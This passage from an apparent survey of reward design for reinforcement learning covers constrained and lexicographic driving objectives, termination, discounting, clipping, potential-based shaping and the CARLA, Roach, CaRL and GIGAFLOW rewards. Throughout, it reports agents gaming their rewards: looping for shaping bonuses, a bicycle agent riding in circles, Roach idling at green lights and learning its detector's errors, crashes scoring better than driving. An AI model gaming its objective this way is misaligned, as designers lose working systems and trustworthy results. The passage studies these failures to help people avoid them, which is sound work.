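This approach is appealing because people can often name a tolerable number of collisions more easily than a penalty for each one, but meeting the limit is harder than naming it. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained five constrained algorithms on simulated replays of recorded traffic, counting 2 violation points for crashing or leaving the road. On 1,000 test scenes from Waymo's data, a Lagrangian method reached the destination in 81% of scenes and averaged 2.03 points, compared with 0.16 for the expert driver. When they gave the agent a prediction of how soon its next violation would come, success rose to 90% and the average fell to 1.54 points, still nearly ten times the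 expert's. They also report that constrained agents tend to become too cautious, partly because early violations discourage exploration.

A limit on an average does not determine what the car should do about the obstacle in front of it. If collisions and traffic offences have separate limits, their two multipliers act as penalties, and the car crosses the line if the collision multiplier is high enough. Setting both limits to zero is worse, because if the car sometimes has to choose between a collision and an offence, no policy meets both limits and the multipliers keep growing. Censi and colleagues leave infeasibility out of their method because a car whose options are all bad still has to pick the least bad one.

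### Strict priorities

Rulebooks, a method developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, rank rules instead of weighting them. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule is a function that scores how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which x does better. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the double line", the car will cross the line to avoid hitting an obstacle. If saving time ranks below both rules, the car will not cross the line just to save time, however much it would save.

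Self-driving cars already face such choices. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the Tesla's choice as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That ranking would be hard to defend as an explicit priority.

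The violation score matters because the car may have to break the rule. A speed rule that scores 1 for any speeding gives a car already over the limit no incentive to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring speeding by the time spent above the limit, and collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the rules from lowest priority to highest and keeps the violations as small as possible. When a pedestrian steps into the lane, for example, the car may break the minimum-speed or lane-keeping rule to avoid a collision. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar priority order in a learned planner, with collision avoidance first, a rule against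 dangerous overtaking second and a rule about traffic flow last.

Ranking rules in strict order can also produce disturbing results. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two oncoming vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and cannot stop in time. With a single collision rule, it swerves into the other lane, where it has more room to brake and hits more slowly. When a rule against collisions that are the car's fault ranks above a rule against collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits harder. Under that order, avoiding even a slight collision that is the car's fault takes priority over reducing the harm from one that others cause, however severe. Censi and colleagues hold that priorities about safety and liability should be set by national regulation after public debate, not by engineers. Their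 cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Rules within a group can still need weights.

Weights can reproduce a strict priority order if each rule is either broken or kept. Chang and colleagues give each rule an error weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. With four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together. This works for scoring a finished trip, but in a reward function that penalizes violations at every step, nine steps of breaking the lowest rule would outweigh one step of breaking the highest.

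Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because it compares probabilities of outcomes. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the strict version as finding the policies that maximise the first reward, then keeping those among them that maximise the second, and so on. If the first reward penalises collisions, this again ranks staying parked above driving. The definition therefore allows a tolerance. Suppose parking has no risk of collision, slow driving has a risk of 10 in a million per trip and fast driving 20 in a million. With a tolerance of 15 in a million, the first step keeps parking and slow driving, and a second reward for arriving selects slow driving. The tolerance is a level of acceptable risk, but it is measured relative to the safest achievable policy, whereas a constraint sets an absolute limit. Skalse and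 colleagues count this as an advantage, because the designer does not need to know in advance how safe a policy can be.

One of their algorithms learns a separate value estimate for each reward. In each state it discards every action whose first value is more than τ below the best, then filters the rest by the second value. The small losses this allows add up over a trip, but the total loss in the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). For τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 that limit is 1, a hundred times the loss allowed at a single step.

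They prove that the method finds the right policy in finite problems if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, but a designer usually cannot know that gap in advance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few existing methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the recursive formula behind most value-learning algorithms, does not apply to such tasks. They also report that some of these methods never reach the goal. Priorities are easier to use in planners that compare a limited number of candidate trajectories, such as nuTonomy's, than in learning.

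### Leaving the weights until after training

Some weights, such as the price of fuel in an example from Knox and colleagues, change faster than a designer can retrain a policy. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the outcomes separate and learns a set of policies, so that somebody can choose among them later.

With a weighted sum, choosing between trained policies later takes only arithmetic and no further training. Suppose one policy averages 20 minutes and 1.2 litres of fuel per trip, and another 25 minutes and 0.8 litres. If a minute is worth $0.20 and fuel costs $2 per litre, the trips cost $6.40 and $6.60, so the faster policy is better. If fuel costs $3 per litre, they cost $7.60 and $7.40, so the slower one is better. A related technique, successor features, stores the expected totals of time and fuel for each state and action, which lets a car combine the policies it has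 learned as the weights change.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* has separate rewards for a fast ride, a comfortable ride and an emergency stop, and lets the passenger choose among them by request. Letting the passenger choose seems reasonable for speed and comfort, which mostly concern the passenger, but it would be a poor way to set the weight on collisions with other people.

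This approach leaves the choice between crossing the double line and hitting the obstacle until after training. Training may produce one policy that crosses the line and another that brakes and hits the obstacle, and whoever sets the weights before the trip decides which one the car uses. If none of the trained policies swerves, no choice of weights will make the car swerve.

### When an episode ends

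All of these methods add up outcomes until the episode ends, so the rule for ending it is part of the task. Suppose an agent driving a car gets a reward of −1 for each step, except that a step ending in a crash gives −20 and stops the episode. If the agent is 50 steps from its goal, it gets −50 for driving there and −20 for crashing at once. Crashing is the best policy from anywhere more than 20 steps away, and a better algorithm would only find that policy sooner. The designer can make the crash penalty larger than the total penalty for the longest trip. It may be more accurate to also penalize the agent for the delay a crash causes, since the passengers still have to reach their destination.

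A time limit can have the same effect. This example adds a penalty of 0.005 per step, at ten steps a second, to the earlier rewards of +10, 0 and −50. If a parked car stays in the episode until time runs out, it gets −30 with a 10-minute limit, which is better than the −50 for an immediate crash, but −60 with a 20-minute limit, which is worse.

Often the time limit exists only to keep training manageable, and the real trip would have continued. Knox distinguishes this kind of time-out from a true end, such as arrival, where the value of everything afterwards is zero. At a time-out, the algorithm should add its estimate of the rewards still to come from the last state. If a program uses zero in both cases, the agent learns that reaching the time limit cancels its remaining penalties.

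### Discounting and step length

Driving simulators often use steps of a tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, an event one minute away is 600 steps ahead and keeps 0.99⁶⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.2%. The carefully derived penalty of −500,000 then counts as about −1,200 when the car decides whether to turn onto an icy road where it would crash a minute later. Knox recommends working out how long a reward takes to fall to a tenth of its value, which for steps of this length comes to:

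| Discount factor | Time to fall to 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | about 4 minutes |

Changing the step length changes these times. If the car acts every 0.4 seconds and γ stays at 0.99, an event a minute away is only 150 steps ahead and keeps 22% of its weight. To preserve the original task, the designer would have to lower γ to 0.99⁴, about 0.961. Penalties per step also need adjusting. A penalty of 1 per step adds up to twice as much per minute if the steps are half as long, while the penalty for a crash stays the same.

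Knox advises against discounting when defining a task whose episodes end. A learning algorithm may still need a discount factor to keep training stable, usually 0.99 or less in the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen. That discount factor is part of the algorithm rather than the task, so the designer should compare finished policies by their undiscounted return.

### Constants and clipping

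Adding a constant c to every reward changes the undiscounted return of a trajectory with T steps from G to G + cT. If all episodes have the same length, every return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of trajectories doesn't change. If lengths vary, a positive c encourages the agent to prolong the episode and a negative c encourages it to finish early.

For the agent 50 steps from its goal, adding 1 to every reward makes the reward 0 for an ordinary step and −19 for a crash. The agent no longer does better by crashing at once, but it also has no reason to hurry. Adding 2 instead gives the agent a reward for delaying, as it did in the grid. A programmer who shifts rewards to make them all positive may therefore change the task.

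Some learning programs clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so that extreme values don't disrupt training. This shrinks large penalties the most. Knox gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. If staying parked earns 0, driving is worthwhile under the original rewards only if the agent makes more than a million successful trips per crash. After clipping, a crash earns −1, and one successful trip offsets it. A policy that crashes on 40% of its trips then has an expected return of 0.2 per trip, which is better than staying parked. Dividing all the rewards by a million would also bring them into range and would preserve the ranking of policies, but reaching the goal would then earn only 0.000001, so little that the agent might never learn to drive towards it.

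## Adding guidance without changing the task

A reward that measures the right outcome may be almost useless for training if the agent receives it only on success. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. In runs where the arm reached the goal by chance, the agent soon learned the best policy. In many other runs, the arm never reached the goal, and the return stayed at zero throughout training. Even after a first success, the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred movements contributed to it.

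Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward as it works on the task. The agent learns from R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the shaping reward, but the designer still judges the policy by R. The difficulty is finding an F that speeds up learning without changing which policies are best.

### How a bonus for progress goes wrong

Suppose the delivery robot is 5 cells from its goal and earns 1 for arriving, with γ = 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Going straight there earns five bonuses and the arrival reward, which come to 4.75 after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever earns a bonus on every second step, which comes to 5.26, so the robot does better by never arriving. Without discounting, the return from the loop has no upper limit. Knox uses this bonus, on its own, as an example of a misaligned reward function.

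*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

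A penalty for each step doesn't always stop an agent from moving back and forth to collect a bonus. In Klassen's example, every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward, moving forward gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so each pair of moves adds 1 to the return, and enough pairs outweigh the 100. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't build up this way, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it may still change which trajectories rank higher, for example if the robot makes a detour to collect it.

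### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to make the agent pay for moving away from the goal. The designer chooses a potential function Φ(s), which gives each state a number for how promising it is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding this F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if Φ is a poor guide. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the result to Porteus in 1975.

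The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a trajectory. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps only two terms are left:

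γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The discounted shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. This changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For the robot, let Φ(s) be minus the number of cells to the goal. Moving from 5 cells away to 4 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. The table gives the discounted returns, including the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

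| Policy | No shaping | Bonus of 1 per step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.66 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 5 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The potential adds exactly 5 to each return, so the robot again does best by walking to the goal. The robot still collects some shaping reward if it loops. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common statement that it collects none, explaining that the proof shows that no policy can gain an advantage over the others by looping.

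The factor γ in the formula is easy to overlook. Omitting it, so that the formula becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. If γ is 0.99, the added reward for waiting in a state with a potential of 50 should be −0.5 per step, but this mistake makes it 0. The agent can then gain by moving to a high-potential state and staying there.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment or its reward, no other form of F is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other forms may still be harmless in a particular environment.

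Under the theorem, the designer is free to choose the potential Φ. The ideal potential for a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from it. With that potential, the best action in any state has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can tell them apart after one step. A designer who knew these values would have little need for reinforcement learning, but an estimate may be enough. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. When the agent had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, they made the potential rise with each flag. If the estimated number of steps for the whole task is 40, each flag adds 8.

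### Episodes that end and potentials that change

If an episode ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may favour one ending over another. Suppose there is no discounting, the potential is 10 minus the distance to the goal, and the robot can fall down a staircase one cell from the goal. From 5 cells away, going to the staircase and falling earns 9 − 5 = 4 in shaping reward, while waiting at the start until time runs out earns 0. To prevent this, the designer sets Φ to 0 in every state that ends an episode. The last step then subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves, so both endings earn −5.

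Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule when a time limit cuts an episode short. The rule is necessary if the program treats the time limit as a true end. No correction is needed if the program instead adds an estimate of the rewards still to come, as Knox recommends for time-outs, because shaping already lowers an accurate estimate by Φ(s_T).

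Setting the final potential to 0 also limits how large the other potentials should be. On the step into the goal, the agent receives the goal reward minus the potential of the previous state, which is negative if that potential is larger than the goal reward. In their 2026 experiments, Müller and Kudenko kept the potential below 0.9 for a goal reward of 1.

Designers may also want to improve the potential during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the theorem to this case with the shaping reward γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), where Φₖ is the potential at step k. The agent gains the same potential on entering a state as it gives up on leaving, so the terms still cancel. They would not cancel if the program revised the potential between entry and exit. An agent that entered a state with potential 4, and left after the program had lowered that potential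 to 1, would keep the difference of 3.

This mistake is easy to make in deep reinforcement learning because many algorithms store past steps and train on them again. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only the arrival term of a stored step. Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward, but the agent then has to learn from rewards that change whenever the potential is revised.

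### Shaping as a starting estimate

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that good initial estimates can have the same effect as potential-based shaping. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return after taking action a in state s. After every step, the program moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward r plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state.

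Suppose two learners have the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The error that the first learner corrects after each step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner has the same error, because its estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current state. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the difference between them remains Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners make the same choices under any rule that depends only on how the actions compare, as nearly all rules in use do.

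The equivalence also shows how shaping can fail to speed up learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In 2025, Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential on a 25 × 25 grid, and agents whose estimates all started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Estimates that are too high make the agent try every action, while estimates that are too low make it repeat whichever poor action it tried first. Starting at 0 gave fast but unstable learning, and starting at 0.01 fixed the instability.

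It is hard to set the initial estimates of a neural network this precisely. Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. In theory this does not change the ranking of policies, but it improved learning in their experiments, including some with neural networks. They also describe how the agent can lose reward for a small improvement, which a constant cannot fully prevent. For example, with γ = 0.99, a move that raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1.

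The theorem therefore covers the best policies for R + F, but does not determine which policy a neural network will have learned when training stops. Knox notes that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that values are stored in a table. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary dense rewards, though it was less sensitive to how the designer scaled the reward terms.

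### Guidance that adapts during training

In their 2026 experiments with robot arms, Müller and Kudenko learned the potential during training. A small vision-language model compared pairs of camera images and chose the one closer to the goal, and a second network learned the potential from these choices. In all five tasks of the main comparison, the agent learned faster than with the success reward alone, although progress was slower and less reliable in the kitchen tasks. Adding the learned potential directly to the reward worked about as well in two tasks but interfered with learning in the other three.

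The vision-language model was often wrong, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. To study the effect of these errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. On a door-opening task, agents began to learn faster once 60% of the choices were right. When every choice was wrong, they learned more slowly at first than with the success reward alone, but still learned to open the door. These results are encouraging for designers who have only a rough idea of what progress looks like, though they come from a simulated task in which the agent could also find the goal by chance.

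Exploration bonuses are harder to add without changing the task, because they depend on what the agent has already seen. Bahrpeyma reviews several attempts by Forbes and colleagues. In one, the program subtracts each bonus before the episode ends, adjusting the amount for discounting. With γ = 0.99, it must subtract 2.73 to cancel a bonus of 1 given 100 steps earlier. Their 2025 method, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only when it would make an action look better than one the agent currently estimates to be best under the true reward. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. ADOPS uses the agent's own estimates, so it is probably least reliable early in training.

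Bahrpeyma concludes that theory covers when shaping is safe much more fully than when it helps. Little theory exists on how a changing shaping reward interacts with neural networks and stored experience, so designers still have to test whether an adaptive method speeds up learning on their task.

### Other ways to help a learner

A designer can use any shaping reward temporarily by training on R + βF and lowering β from 1 to 0, so that the agent finishes training on the true reward alone. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar approach for a collision penalty, raising it to its full value during training. However, the agent starts this last stage with habits it learned from F. If the delivery robot has learned to step back and forth, it may continue long after the bonus is gone, because it has rarely reached the goal and has little evidence that anything else is better.

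The designer can make the task easier at first without changing the reward, by starting the robot next to the goal and moving the starting point back as the robot improves. A robot that picks one of four directions at random has about one chance in 1,000 of walking straight to the goal from 5 cells away, but one in four from an adjacent cell. The designer needs a way to put the robot in each starting position, which is simple in a simulator but may take a lot of work with a real arm and cup.

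The designer can use demonstrations in two ways. One is to train the initial policy to imitate them, so that the agent sometimes succeeds from the start. An existing controller can also provide a good initial policy. The other is to build a potential that is higher in states further along a demonstrated route. Imperfect demonstrations are less of a problem in a potential, because the potential doesn't change which policy is best.

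An agent can also learn from failures if the goal is changed afterwards. Suppose a robot sets out for the printer room and ends up in the kitchen. The trajectory receives no reward, but it shows how to reach the kitchen. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the place the robot reached as the goal and recomputes the reward. A policy that takes the goal as an input can learn from this and may later find the printer room more easily. The method suits tasks defined by a final position. It would be a poor way to learn to drive if it treated ending up in a ditch as a success.

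### Whether designers should shape rewards at all

Knox and colleagues worry mainly that unsafe shaping can look like a success. The agent learns faster, but the best policy under the new reward is worse than before, and the designer may not notice. Most of the driving papers they reviewed use shaping. The reward in one penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another paper reports that its racing car did not follow the best line because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

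A fuel penalty also discourages some safe behaviour, such as accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues reply that people care about fuel. If the weights are right, the agent will give up safety for fuel only when people would consider the exchange worthwhile. But nobody wants a car in the centre of its lane for its own sake, so an agent that gives up safety for this may earn a higher return while driving worse.

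Shaping is useful because even a reward that specifies the task perfectly doesn't help an agent that never receives it, such as the robot arms that never reached their goal. Preserving the optimal policy is also of limited use to agents that can't plan far enough ahead to find it, like those Sorg and colleagues studied. A reward that changes the optimal policy may serve them better.

The disagreement over shaping rewards is mainly about those that aren't guaranteed to leave the task unchanged. Potential-based shaping has this guarantee, and for a tabular learner it is equivalent to putting knowledge into the initial value estimates, which Sutton and Barto advise.

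By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies for whatever reward R the designer has written, including a bad one. In driving, the designer must therefore decide whether a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane belongs in R or in the shaping term F. Once R and F are separate, Knox recommends plotting both the true and the shaped return during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping. With a fixed potential, the two discounted returns from a given starting state should always differ by the same amount, so a changing gap suggests a bug, such as a potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode.

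## Reward functions in use for driving and for robots

Published driving rewards seldom separate the true reward from the shaping reward, so a reader has to work out what each term is for. Many of the best-known examples come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

### The original CARLA reward

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, released the simulator together with a baseline agent that learned to drive from camera images. Its reward for each step had five terms:

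r = −1000Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δ means the change since the previous step, and d is the remaining distance to the goal in kilometres, so a metre of progress earns a reward of 1. The speed v is in km/h, c is the damage from collisions so far, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane.

Every term is a change, so penalties cancel when the car undoes what it did. A car gets −2 for driving fully onto the pavement and +2 for leaving, however long it stayed. The detour lowers the return only because later rewards are discounted. Knox and colleagues report that the first author thinks the discount factor γ was 0.99. With that value and steps of a tenth of a second, ten seconds on the pavement lower the return by 2 − 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27, the same as losing 1.3 metres of progress.

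The size of the collision penalty depends on the units of c. Knox and colleagues describe c as running from 0 to 1, so the worst possible crash would reduce the reward by 0.00002, which is the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, however, mention a large negative reward for hitting pedestrians, so they may have measured c on another scale. If c were a physical impulse, a 1,500 kg car that hit a wall at 10 metres per second would lose 0.3. On either scale, the main deterrent is that a collision ended the episode, so the car could earn no further reward for progress.

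With other traffic on the road, the agent completed only 7% of trips in the town where it had trained, compared with 83% for an agent that imitated recorded driving and 77% for a conventional system of separate modules. It had practised for the equivalent of 12 days, while the imitating agent learned from 14 hours of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pointed to the difficulty of the task, the lack of data augmentation and the time needed to tune the algorithm in a slow simulator, and did not blame the reward. They ran no experiment to separate the causes they suggested.

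### Roach and the desired speed

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) gives its agent, Roach, detailed feedback at every step. Hand-written rules set a target speed and position for the car, and the reward measures how closely the car matches them.

| Term | Reward per step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − \|speed − desired speed\| / 6 | drive at 6 m/s on a clear road and slow down for obstacles |
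| Position | −0.5 per metre from the centre of the route | stay in lane |
| Heading | −1 per radian away from the direction of the route | point along the lane |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 | avoid weaving |
| End of episode | −1, and a further −1 per m/s of speed for collisions and for running red lights or stop signs | avoid serious violations |

The episode also ends, with a reward of −1, if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the route or stands still for 90 seconds.

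A car that travels at 5 m/s on a clear road, 0.2 metres off centre and 0.05 radians off course, receives a reward of 1 − 0.17 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.68 per step. It doesn't have to reach a goal to receive this reward, so it gets useful feedback even early in training. Zhang and colleagues say the speed term helped training substantially.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Roach learned the mistakes of the rule-based detector used in its reward, which lowers the desired speed towards zero when the detector finds an obstacle ahead. On motorways Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the detector had counted them as obstacles. It tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's field of view did not cover vehicles and pedestrians on the right. The researchers suggest a better detector or a less artificial reward.

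*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with position. A route planner chooses in advance which lane the car should use and where it should change lanes. If another car is blocking the lane change, Roach has to stop and wait, but it often crashed instead.

### Waiting at green lights

When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, some of the agents stopped at traffic lights and stayed after the light turned green. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly, so an agent that sits through the green phase soon earns the full reward again, with no risk of a collision.

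Waiting at a green light can give a beginner a higher return than driving. Suppose the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30, with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99. At the start of a green phase, the return is about 59 from waiting and about 68 from driving on at a reward of 0.68 per step, so a competent driver should go. But a beginner who has a 5% chance of crashing in each second of driving can expect only about 43 from driving on.

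This fits what Jaeger and colleagues saw. The waiting appeared early in training, after roughly 2 million steps in their example, and many of the agents later stopped doing it. One fully trained agent still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably to improve its chance of reaching the next light while it was red.

Designers still write reward functions as sums of terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for distance travelled, a smaller one for speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre and a penalty of 40 for crashing or leaving the road. If distance travelled is measured in metres, the crash penalty equals the reward for 40 metres of progress.

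### CaRL: one reward, multiplied by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a product. Their reward for step t is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step, so a whole trip can earn at most 100. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 when the car does nothing wrong. T is a penalty at the end of an episode. The soft penalties in CARLA are as follows.

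| Violation | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre, outside junctions | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| On course to hit something within a second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | 1 − n/12, where n is how many of six comfort limits the car breaks, for the next 500 steps |

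Six major infractions end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other four.

If the route is 1 km long and the car covers 1 metre in a step, RC is 0.1. A car that does this while 2 km/h over the limit and halfway between the lane centre and the marking earns 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375. A car that doesn't move, such as one waiting at a green light, earns nothing, however well it keeps to its lane.

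The design follows the textbook advice to reward outcomes and not methods, with some exceptions such as the lane-centre factor. Without that factor, the agent still learned to drive but ignored lanes. The reward does not include travel time, because Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to create urgency.

The reward also penalizes crashes very lightly. A car that covers half the route and then crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49, and a car that never sets out earns 0. By the test of the indifference point, this reward ranks a guaranteed crash halfway along the route above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that agents early in training would not learn to stay still. They designed the reward to match CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction and also gives credit for the part of a trip before a crash.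 The agent learns to avoid collisions because they cut off later progress, without anyone having decided how bad a collision is.

### What happened with larger mini-batches

Jaeger and colleagues trained both rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of driving data and improves the policy a little. Each update averages over a mini-batch of recorded steps, and larger mini-batches make it practical to spread the work over many simulators. The table shows the driving score, out of 100, on 36 routes with planned hazards, averaged over five training runs.

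| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The detailed reward was better at the usual size but failed almost completely at the larger one, because on many routes the agent did not drive. Under the formula, a stationary car on a clear road, in the middle of its lane, gets 0 from every term. An agent early in training that moves at 3 m/s but is a metre off centre and 0.3 radians off course gets 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3. Moving therefore scores worse than standing still until the agent learns to steer. By the end of training these agents had begun to accelerate but still couldn't steer.

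Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that the noisy updates from small mini-batches can help a policy escape a poor solution, and that larger mini-batches remove this noise. The experiment compares one detailed reward with one simple reward, so it doesn't prove that every additive reward will fail in the same way.

With 300 million steps of experience and a mini-batch of 16,384, the simple reward reached a driving score of 64 after a week of training on a machine with eight graphics processors. The improvement was larger than the rise from 38 suggests, because the final version of the agent, which had a wider view of the road and other changes, scored only 31 after 10 million steps. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but nobody gave its reward the same amount of training.

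PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, still did better, with 73. It reads the type and parameters of upcoming hazards from the simulator, and has special rules for some types. No real car would have this information. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4.

On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, CaRL scored higher with an additive reward than with its product reward. Jaeger and colleagues first trained it with the product reward plus a bonus for every step the car survived. The bonus was necessary because each scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and without it the agents drove aggressively. This version scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car. They then added up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training to a billion steps. The new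 version scored 93.1, compared with 92.1 for nuPlan's best rule-based planner.

An additive reward made driving worse in CARLA, where a stationary car could collect the rewards for speed, comfort and safety. It was usable in nuPlan, where the simulator starts each scene with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver it replaces, so the agent cannot begin by standing still.

### GIGAFLOW: many weights in one policy

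GIGAFLOW, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), keeps the long sum of reward terms but does not commit to one set of weights. It trains by self-play, with copies of one policy driving all the cars in the simulation. At the start of an episode, each car gets weights drawn at random from a range, and the policy receives them as an input. The policy therefore learns to drive for any weights in that range, and the designer chooses the weights after training.

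Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give the terms and ranges of a closely related version:

| Term | Range of weights in training |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | always 1, but the required distance varies from 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision | −0 to −3, and a further −0.1 per m/s of speed |
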